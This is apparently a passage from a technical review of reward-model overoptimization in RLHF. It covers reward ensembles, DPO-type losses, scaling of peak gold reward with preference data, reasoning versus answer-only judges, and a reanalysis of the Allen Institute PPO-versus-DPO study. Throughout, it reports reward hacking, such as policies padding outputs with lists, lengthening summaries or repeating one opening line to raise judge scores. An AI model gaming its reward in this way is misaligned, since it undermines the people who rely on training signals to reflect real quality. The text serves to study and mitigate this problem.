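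The labels are also unrealistically consistent. The gold model gives a pair of responses the same label every time, even when the two are nearly equal, whereas InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with one another. The team tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, found the results noisier and went back to fixed labels. With human labels, the threshold near 2,000 comparisons would probably be higher. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later addressed both problems by using noisy labels and a 70-billion-parameter gold model from a different family.

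There is also a gap between a judge's verdict and what people want. In the riddle, a small example of this, the gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the experiment counted the wrong answer as an improvement. In the forum post, leogao wrote that the mismatch between labels and human intent plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. The paper's curves can't show this mismatch because they treat the gold score as the truth by definition.

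## Later simulated-judge experiments with other training methods and judges

Two reward models of the same size, trained on the same comparisons, can be equally accurate on held-out data and still give different scores to the responses a policy learns to write. Gao and colleagues mention several seeds for only one of their plots, so the 2022 results provide little evidence about such differences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the random seed as a separate factor.

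### Two kinds of random seed

The Google team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the team then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), helpful dialogue, and factually consistent news summaries.

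The 25 models perform almost equally well on held-out data. Their average accuracy on TL;DR was 65.8%, 69.3% and 71.4% at the three sizes, with a standard deviation below 1 point at each size. Their scores differ more once one of them is used to select responses. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, it scores the winner 2.21 higher on average than an unselected summary. The gain is 89% as large when measured by reward models that share its pretraining seed, and 76% as large when measured by those with other pretraining seeds. At 220 million parameters the figures are 94% and 80%, so larger models did not close the gap.

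A likely explanation is that the preference data constrain a reward model's scores only on responses similar to those in the data. On less similar responses, the scores depend on features the model learned in pretraining, and changing the fine-tuning seed leaves most of those features in place. Models with the same pretraining therefore tend to extrapolate in the same way and make the same mistakes.

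An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, should help to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Combining them requires a small change to the training loss, because the Bradley–Terry loss lets the zero point of each member's scores vary from prompt to prompt. A member whose scores for one prompt were all 3 points too high would never give the ensemble its lowest score for that prompt, whatever it had learned about the responses. Eisenstein's team added a weak penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which pulls every member towards the same zero.

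Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. The next table shows how often the TL;DR summary with the highest average score across members, out of 64 candidates, beat a summary from the SFT policy, as judged by T5-XXL, a larger T5 model.

| Reward-model size | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
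| 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Using fresh pretraining seeds gave about twice the gain of using fresh fine-tuning seeds at every model size. Model size had a much larger effect over the range tested. On this task, one 3-billion-parameter model matched five 770-million-parameter models, which have 3.85 billion parameters in total. On the dialogue task, the five smaller models did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%.

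### A KL penalty whose effect reverses

The PPO experiments crossed ensemble type with reward-model size and with the weight of the KL penalty. Gao's team had varied the penalty at only one reward-model size, so these runs add some of the missing combinations. The scores below are average T5-XXL rewards on TL;DR, and each ensemble uses its median member's score.

| Reward-model size | KL weight | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
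|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.21 | 2.43 |
| 770M | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 2.01 |
| 220M | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.94 | −0.87 |

Cutting the penalty to a tenth raised the reward by 0.94 with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model but lowered it by 1.39 with a single 220-million-parameter one. The change of sign matters because stretching the outcome scale cannot remove it. A study that varied only the penalty would have led to opposite recommendations depending on which reward model it used.

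The value of an ensemble also depends on the penalty weight. At weights of 0.3 and 0.5, which the table omits, the three kinds of reward model finished within 0.05 of each other at every size. The policy hardly changes at these weights, so it has little opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. At a weight of 0.01, the pretraining ensemble beat the single model by 0.58 to 0.92, while the fine-tuning ensemble gave a clear benefit only at 3 billion parameters.

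These runs don't settle whether a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and evaluated only the final policy, whereas the 2022 claim was about how gold reward changes with KL distance throughout training.

The comparison between the two kinds of seed is among the best controlled in this literature, because both ensembles have the same number of members, the same model size and the same preference data. However, a pretraining seed changes both the initial parameters and the text sample, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison between an ensemble and a single model is less well controlled, since the ensemble also uses five times the computation. The PPO tables give one figure per setting and no error bars. For dialogue, the runs with the largest reward models used half the batch size of the others over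 the same number of steps, so reward-model size changed together with the amount of training. The team never varied policy size within a task.

The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their errors, as the 2022 gold model may have done. The team therefore re-evaluated the 3-billion-parameter models with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on that data and was given a written instruction for judging. Ensembles still performed better, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking under PPO, with win rates falling as KL grew.

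Ensembles also failed when all members shared the same error. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After PPO, roughly half the outputs were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. In the news task, the policy wrote short summaries with few numbers, which are hard to get factually wrong. Ensembles helped little there, and the type of seed hardly mattered. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, based on results with synthetic labels.

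Because ensembles require training and running several reward models, later work has tried to get similar protection from a single one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute how far the reward model's last layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. They then shrink the updates from responses that would need only a small change. Their method had the highest win rate under a gold model in most settings, in a comparison that included an ensemble method. However, it treats the features below the last layer as fixed, and the results on pretraining seeds suggest that much of the uncertainty lies in those features.

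### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Methods like DPO have no reward-model size to vary, because the policy's own probabilities define the reward, but they still overoptimize. The main experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers all 63 combinations of three losses, three sizes of the open language model Pythia (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven values of $\beta$. Every policy started from supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR and was then trained for one pass over 92,000 human comparisons.

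The three losses use the same margin $m$ between the preferred and the rejected response, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, IPO (identity preference optimization) minimises $(m-1)^2$, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) minimises $\max(0, 1-m)$. They differ in how they treat a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. At $m = 3$, the DPO loss is about 0.05 and still falls slowly as the margin widens. The SLiC loss is 0 and its gradient is zero. The IPO loss is 4, and training pushes the margin back towards 1.

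Under all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With loose penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies often peaked after a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter policy reached the largest KL distance for a given $\beta$, and its win rate started to fall almost immediately. IPO produced smaller KL distances than the other losses for a given $\beta$, and the largest IPO policy showed little or no decline in win rate. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a different preference dataset.

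Because the grid is complete, it can show whether the losses respond differently to policy size, but both $\beta$ and policy size need careful interpretation. The same $\beta$ has a different strength in each loss, so comparing losses at equal $\beta$ partly compares how far the policies have moved from the reference model. Plotting results against KL only partly solves this. In the 2022 experiments, enlarging the policy while holding the reward model fixed made little difference to overoptimization. In DPO-type training, however, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. Any benefit of size could therefore come entirely from better reward modelling, which would fit the 2022 results, or partly from the policy itself. The grid cannot separate these explanations because the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network.

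The reason policies overoptimize is less obvious when training never queries a reward model on new responses. The paper's explanation is that a finite set of comparisons does not fully determine the policy. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, that the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and that the data contain one vote for each of those two over the other. The DPO loss is smallest when the policy keeps the first two equally likely, whether it gives each of them half the probability or gives nearly all of it to the third response, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible responses, which leaves a lot of room for probability to shift to unjudged ones.

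### What changes when GPT-4 supplies the gold score

The study replaces gold reward with the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 Turbo prefers to the human-written summary of the same post. In the 2022 set-up, the gold model labelled the training comparisons, so a proxy that learned those labels perfectly would have matched the gold model. Here people labelled the comparisons and GPT-4 graded the results, so a policy could fully satisfy the labellers and still score worse with GPT-4 if their preferences differ. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two judges. An advantage of using GPT-4 is that it comes from a different model family than the Pythia policies, so it is less likely to reward errors it shares with them.

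The scale also differs. Gold reward has no upper limit, whereas a win rate can't exceed 100%, and a one-point gain near that limit is a larger improvement than one near 50%. The 2022 formula gives zero at $d = 0$, but the policy already wins some comparisons at that point, so fitting win rates requires an offset that the printed equation lacks.

Each win rate is computed from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points near 50%. The hump that recurs across losses and sizes is much better supported than the order of any two neighbouring values of $\beta$.

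The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao's team had used for best-of-$n$, fit about as well as that curve. The win rates therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which of the two 2022 formulas is better.

Finally, DPO, SLiC and IPO train no separate proxy whose score can be plotted against the gold score. The closest substitute is the policy's implicit reward, so the team checked how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. Under DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. Under IPO, the two had a weak positive relation when models of all sizes were pooled, but not among models of the same size, because larger models did better on both.

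### How the peak grows with preference data

The 2022 study found that more comparisons raise the peak but gave no clean formula for it. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model and tested it. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of gold reward among responses, and $p$ the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The largest possible gain in gold reward is then roughly

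$$\Delta \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\,\log(pM)\}}.$$

Two separate limits produce the minimum. The first is the bell-curve relation between reward and KL from the 2022 set-up, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any others, so at best it can pick the highest-reward one of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and a more careful version of the argument gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

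If $p$ is 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, the data limit is $2.87\sigma$ with 3,000 comparisons and $4.17\sigma$ with 300,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the limit by 45%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one lets the policy change in ways the data can't guide.

The 2022 curves follow a single reward model as the policy moves away from its starting point, and they rise and then fall. The new formula rises with $\sqrt{K}$ and then stays flat, because it bounds what the best possible use of the data could achieve. An actual policy that keeps optimising an imperfect proxy can fall well below that bound. The experiments test only how the height of the peak depends on $M$, so they extend the 2022 curves in a direction that Gao's team left open and don't replace them.

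The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad's team collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched for the highest gold reward using two optimisation methods that don't train a policy. One was best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 samples, a nominal distance of about 8 nats. The other, tilting, weights each of the 8,192 responses by the exponential of its proxy reward, which approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised training. In the noisy condition, they drew each label at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

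The formula predicts that the peak is a linear function of $\sqrt{\log M}$. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) by this form and by two alternatives in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
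| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

Across all ten settings, the predicted form explains between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variance. It fits much better than $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$, but its advantage over a plain logarithm is small, and for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels the plain logarithm fits slightly better. A small difference is expected because $\log M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over this interval its square root departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of the total rise. The experiment is convincing evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weak evidence for the square root. The main support for the square root is the derivation, which assumes bell-shaped rewards, and the gold scores were skewed for all four prompts that the team inspected.

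Three proxy sizes, two kinds of label and two methods make twelve cells, but the two that combine a 4-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels are missing. Including both methods took little extra work, because they reuse the same pool of responses. A more serious problem is that $M$, the total number of comparisons, is confounded with other factors. The team held the number of comparisons per prompt at 300 and increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Each proxy made one pass through its data in batches of 600 comparisons, so training ranged from a single update to 500. Data volume, variety of prompts and length of training therefore all grew together. Gao's team had run a small check that separated repeated passes from new data, and a similar one would be useful here. A laboratory that collected more comparisons on the same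 prompts might see a quite different curve.

### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

The proxies so far return a number, whereas a generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict, possibly after reasoning. Raychev and colleagues compared the two styles in creative writing. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 that answers without reasoning. They trained it on pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label more stories, and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

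The policies were also Qwen3 models, trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the DPO loss used only the pairs whose summed verdict was not a tie. Every 10 steps, the gold model rated the policy on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

At every size, reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on fixed pairs of human stories, but policies mostly reached a higher Elo when trained with answer-only judges. The next table shows a policy's highest Elo with an answer-only judge minus its highest Elo with a reasoning judge. A dash marks a combination that was not in the matched comparison.

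| Policy size | Judge 0.6B | Judge 1.7B | Judge 4B | Judge 8B | Judge 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | – | – | −35 | – | – |
| 1.7B | – | – | +113 | – | – |
| 4B | +41 | +145 | +135 | +41 | +269 |
| 8B | – | – | +302 | – | – |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight comparisons, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The 95% intervals exclude zero in five comparisons, but they account only for chance in the recorded matches. Each cell had one training run, so it is unknown how much a new seed would change these numbers.

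As the table shows, the team ran eight of the 20 possible combinations of policy and judge size, forming a cross centred on 4 billion parameters. For answer-only judges, the team's fitted lines give gains of 176 Elo per doubling of the policy and 136 per doubling of the judge, and gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. But every cell has at least one factor at 4 billion, so the results can't show whether a large policy benefits more than a small one from a large judge. The fit explains about 95% of the variation among the 16 runs, but this doesn't settle the question, because a model without that interaction can fit a cross well.

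### The gap between accuracy and usefulness

The cleanest evidence that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy comes from a smaller experiment within the study. The team saved seven versions of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge during its own training. Accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the step-250 judge trained a better policy than the step-300 judge. Both judges had the same format and training method, so these can't explain the difference. This is a single comparison with one run per judge, so the result could still be luck. These runs also used 40,000 prompts, compared with 90,000 in the main runs.

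There are good reasons to expect such a gap. The accuracy test uses human stories, while training uses the policy's current outputs. A reversed label also changes the DPO update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with equal error rates can push a policy in different directions. The trainer drops pairs that the judge calls tied, so the choice of judge also determines which pairs the policy learns from.

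Policies trained with reasoning judges declined in a way that looks like overoptimization. In one arena with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. Across all eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between peak and final step with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges. Larger policies peaked sooner under reasoning judges, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao's team had expected larger policies to peak sooner but did not find this.

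In a separate sweep of $\beta$ from 0.1 down to 0.002 with an answer-only judge, the gold rating was highest at the loosest setting, 0.002. In the Pythia experiments, loose settings led to a decline. Fresh responses might explain the difference, but the model family, task and judge also differed.

### Three things that changed with the format

Raychev's team trained the answer-only judges by supervised learning on the correct verdict, and the reasoning judges by GRPO with a reward for a correct verdict. The policy experiments therefore changed judge format and training method together. The team also trained a reasoning judge by supervised learning on reasoning traces from a larger model, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy, against 83.2% with GRPO, and they did not use it in the main comparison. The missing combination is an answer-only judge trained with GRPO. The team states explicitly that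 it compares two practical pipelines and does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

A third difference, which may matter more, is that the gold model is itself an answer-only Qwen3 trained by supervised learning, so the answer-only judges resemble it in family, format and training. If they also rate unfamiliar stories as it does, policies trained against them will get high gold ratings whether or not the stories are good. In a possible sign of this, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line with a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judge.

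A second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies of each kind. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. The paper calls this inconclusive, which is true of which format is better, but the result is more informative about the size of the advantage. The two settings in the check had gold gaps of 135 and 269 Elo, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins in 80 pairs. A judge that shared the gold model's preferences would be very unlikely to produce only 42. Much of the measured advantage therefore seems specific to this gold model, although the second judge also followed a different rubric.

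*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Policies trained with reasoning judges built on Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving according to a gold judge, while non-reasoning judges led to severe reward hacking. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model. In both studies, the judge format that did better was the same as the gold judge's.

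Training length is another possible reason for the disagreement. Raychev's main runs ended at about 460 steps, while the policies in the second study improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The second study suggests that these policies had discovered effective strategies for earning high rewards. The faster improvement could reflect better writing, or a trick that works on both the training judge and the gold judge. Telling these apart would require human readers, or at least applying gold judges of both formats to the same policies.

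## PPO against DPO across datasets and reward models: the Allen Institute study

A simulated judge can favour policies trained on scores from its own model family. Benchmarks with known answers avoid much of that problem, because a maths answer is right or wrong whoever marks it. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington used 11 benchmarks to compare four choices: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts the policy responds to during PPO.

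Most runs start from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that the Allen Institute had already put through supervised fine-tuning. The benchmarks form six categories:

- factuality: MMLU
- reasoning: GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and Big-Bench Hard
- coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+
- truthfulness: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions
- safety: ToxiGen and XSTest
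- instruction following: AlpacaEval 1 and 2, and IFEval, which sets instructions that a program can check

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six categories, so TruthfulQA alone counts for a sixth of it and GSM8K for a twelfth. The starting model scores 56.8.

| Experiment | Algorithm | Preference data | Reward model | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data survey | DPO | 14 datasets | None | From the dataset |
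| Algorithm | DPO and PPO | 5 of the 14 | 13B, for PPO | From the dataset |
| Reward model and prompts | PPO | UltraFeedback or a mixture | 13B or 70B | UltraFeedback or remixed |
| Maths prompts | PPO | UltraFeedback or a mixture | 13B or 70B | Three sets of 20,000 |
| Llama 3 check | DPO and PPO | UltraFeedback | 8B or 70B, for PPO | UltraFeedback or remixed |

Two of these experiments test every combination of their factors. One crosses five datasets with two algorithms, and the other crosses two reward-model sizes with two kinds of reward data and two prompt sets. They share only one combination, PPO with a 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model. No DPO run used the mixture, and no run on the four datasets other than UltraFeedback used a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

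### PPO's lead, dataset by dataset

To compare the algorithms, the team used the best dataset of each source type from the DPO survey, plus two more. StackExchange pairs come from votes on a question-and-answer website. Chatbot Arena collects visitors' choices between two anonymous chatbots, and HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in Nectar and UltraFeedback. DPO trained the model directly on each dataset, while PPO trained it on its own responses to the same prompts, scored by a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

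The next table gives the overall scores, followed by PPO's score minus DPO's in five of the six categories. In the sixth, factuality, the two never differ by more than 0.7.

| Dataset | DPO overall | PPO overall | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
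| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and 0.7 on average. Ivison and colleagues conclude from the category averages in the bottom row that PPO helps most with reasoning, coding and safety, but two of those three averages depend heavily on a single dataset.

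PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points over DPO comes entirely from one unusual dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scores 79.4 and DPO scores 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO is slightly behind, by 0.2 points on average. The starting model scores 91.8, so training on Chatbot Arena data made it much less safe with both algorithms, though PPO lowered the score by about half as much. The +2.3 is therefore not evidence that PPO makes models safer in general.

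Nectar also accounts for most of the average difference between PPO and DPO in reasoning and truthfulness. In reasoning, PPO leads by 5.4 points on Nectar, and its average lead falls from 1.3 points to 0.3 when Nectar is excluded. In truthfulness, PPO trails by 8.0 points on Nectar, and its average deficit falls from 2.5 points to 1.1 without it. Coding is the only category in which PPO leads on all five datasets, and its largest lead there is also on Nectar.

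DPO may have moved the policy further than PPO did, which would explain much of the two odd rows. On Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points over the starting model and lowered coding by 6.1, while PPO raised them by 3.5 and 0.5. On Chatbot Arena, DPO lost 24.5 points of safety and PPO lost 12.4. In both cases, PPO's effect looks somewhat like a weaker version of DPO's. This doesn't explain everything, since on Nectar PPO improved reasoning by 3.4 points and DPO lowered it by 2.0. But the team did not match the two algorithms on KL distance, and the same nominal penalty works differently in the two losses, so some of the differences in the table may reflect how far each policy moved. Running DPO on the Chatbot Arena data with a heavier penalty would have tested this with little compute.

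PPO's use of fresh responses may itself explain its lead. The authors noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their steps on maths problems, even without worked examples in the prompt, and this change could matter for reasoning.

PPO's instruction-following average was only 0.1 points above DPO's, although PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to lead on AlpacaEval 1 as well. If the category is the plain average of its three benchmarks, PPO must have lost at least 3 points on IFEval. In that case, PPO gained on the benchmarks scored by an automatic judge and lost on the one scored by a program. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects (2024), that the PPO models were still "extremely yappy" and that their AlpacaEval scores should not be trusted blindly.

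### Equal data and unequal cost

The design gives considerable support to the claim that PPO is better. Both algorithms started from the same policy and used the same labelled comparisons. The team chose most of the datasets for their DPO scores, so any bias from that selection would favour DPO. The paper also reports that PPO's average lead is significant at the 5% level in a paired test.

A paired test asks whether the average difference is large compared with how much the differences vary. The paper does not say which scores it paired, but the five overall averages are the natural choice. Their differences are 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.51, so

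$$t = \frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.0.$$

With four degrees of freedom, this gives $p \approx 0.04$. Recomputing each overall score from the six printed category scores, instead of using the rounded averages, gives $t \approx 2.7$ and $p \approx 0.05$. The result is therefore close to the usual 0.05 threshold, and which side it falls on depends on rounding.

Each cell is a single run, which the authors attribute to the cost. The test still accounts for chance variation between runs, because that variation is part of the spread of the five differences, but it can't separate chance from a real tendency of PPO to help more on some datasets. An appendix table hints at the size of the noise, giving 61.7 for the set-up that scores 62.2 in the main comparison. If those are two runs of the same set-up, a single run has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{2} = 0.35$, and the difference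 between two runs has one of 0.5, which is almost exactly the spread of the five differences. So the overall scores give no reason to think that PPO's lead varies by dataset, though the Chatbot Arena safety score plainly does give one.

Without the safety category, PPO's average lead over DPO falls to about 0.35 points, $t$ falls to 0.9, and PPO is 0.9 points behind DPO on Chatbot Arena. This grid therefore offers only weak evidence for preferring PPO when capabilities are the main concern.

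Holding the amount of labelled data equal is also a choice. To limit the compute needed for PPO, the team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 comparisons, the size of UltraFeedback, and trained both algorithms on the smaller versions. But the earlier DPO survey had used the complete datasets, and DPO scored 57.8 when trained on StackExchange, 58.1 on HH-RLHF and 59.2 on Nectar. These scores are higher than PPO's on the reduced versions (57.3, 57.9 and 58.7), though by at most 0.5.

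Training a 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback took nine hours with DPO. PPO took three days on a pod of 256 TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. A laboratory with plenty of preference data but limited computing time could reasonably prefer DPO on the same results. The controlled comparison is still valid, since it measures how much each algorithm improves a model given a fixed set of labels.

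### A factorial design inside the prompt experiment

PPO can use a reward model larger than its policy. It can also train on prompts without preference data, since the reward model scores the policy's responses. The team tested both options, along with broader training data for the reward model. That data combined UltraFeedback with Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange, HelpSteer (another set of human ratings) and PRM800K (human labels on steps of maths solutions). To make the remixed prompt set, the team added 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 code prompts to UltraFeedback's own, then randomly sampled the pool down to the original 60,908, so roughly 40% of the prompts concern maths or code.

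The paper lists the results by reward model, with two prompt sets for each. The eight rows form a full two-by-two-by-two factorial design, although the authors do not call it one or calculate its effects.

| Reward-model size | Reward data | Training prompts | GSM8K | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| 13B | UltraFeedback | Remixed | 54.5 | 47.8 | 61.9 |
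| 13B | Mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| 13B | Mixture | Remixed | 50.5 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | Remixed | 56.5 | 48.4 | 62.4 |
| 70B | Mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| 70B | Mixture | Remixed | 52.0 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

The main effect of reward-model size on the overall score is $62.03 - 61.65 \approx 0.4$. The table below gives every effect, computed from the eight rows above with one run per cell. Interactions follow the halved convention.

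| Effect | Overall | GSM8K | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: 13B to 70B | +0.4 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Reward data: UltraFeedback to mixture | −1.0 | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| Prompts: UltraFeedback to remixed | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Size × reward data | −0.2 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Size × prompts | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Reward data × prompts | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| All three | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.2 |

The mixture has the largest effect on all three measures, and that effect is harmful. If the run-to-run standard deviation were 0.35, each overall effect would have a standard error of 0.25, which puts reward data at about four standard errors, prompts at two and size at one and a half. Treating the four interactions as pure noise gives a second noise estimate, their root mean square of 0.125, and even the size effect is three times that. Both estimates are crude, but the harm from the mixture is large relative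 to either.

That is odd, because the mixture had improved the 13-billion-parameter reward model when the team tested it directly. The team ran two such tests on each reward model. In best-of-16, every reward model selected from the same sets of responses, so any difference in results came from its scores. RewardBench checks whether a reward model ranks a known better response above a worse one. The 70-billion-parameter models did best at best-of-16, and the 13-billion-parameter mixture model did best on RewardBench. All three scored well above the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model on both tests, but only the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model trained a better policy on UltraFeedback prompts. Raychev and colleagues later found the same gap between accuracy and usefulness with judges of creative writing.

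The factorial design provides some evidence against the explanation that the UltraFeedback-only reward model did better because PPO also used UltraFeedback prompts. If that were the cause, the reward model trained on the mixture should trail by less on the remixed prompts. It trails by more, 1.15 points compared with 0.8 on the UltraFeedback prompts. The test is weak, though, because the remixed set is still about 60% UltraFeedback.

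The authors suspect noise in the StackExchange preferences, many of which concern code. The coding scores are consistent with this. Remixed prompts raised the coding score by 0.6 with UltraFeedback reward models but lowered it by 2.1 with those trained on the mixture. If training on the mixture made the reward models misjudge code, extra code prompts would give the policy more chances to learn their errors. The study did not test this explanation by training a reward model on the mixture without StackExchange.

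### The larger reward model and GSM8K

On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter reward model appears to help much more with clean data, adding 3.5 points with UltraFeedback reward data and 1.0 with the mixture. The paper's claim that a larger reward model can significantly improve maths performance rests mostly on the jump from 53.0 to 58.0 with UltraFeedback prompts. With remixed prompts, the same change of reward model adds only 2.0 points.

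All eight GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be on a sample of 200 questions, the size used in the laboratory's earlier Tülu evaluations. On such a sample, the jump from 53 to 58 is ten questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points from question sampling. The three-way interaction on GSM8K is 1.0, nearly as large as the interaction between size and data, and there was no clear reason to expect it. The interaction between size and data is therefore still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one to test in a replication.

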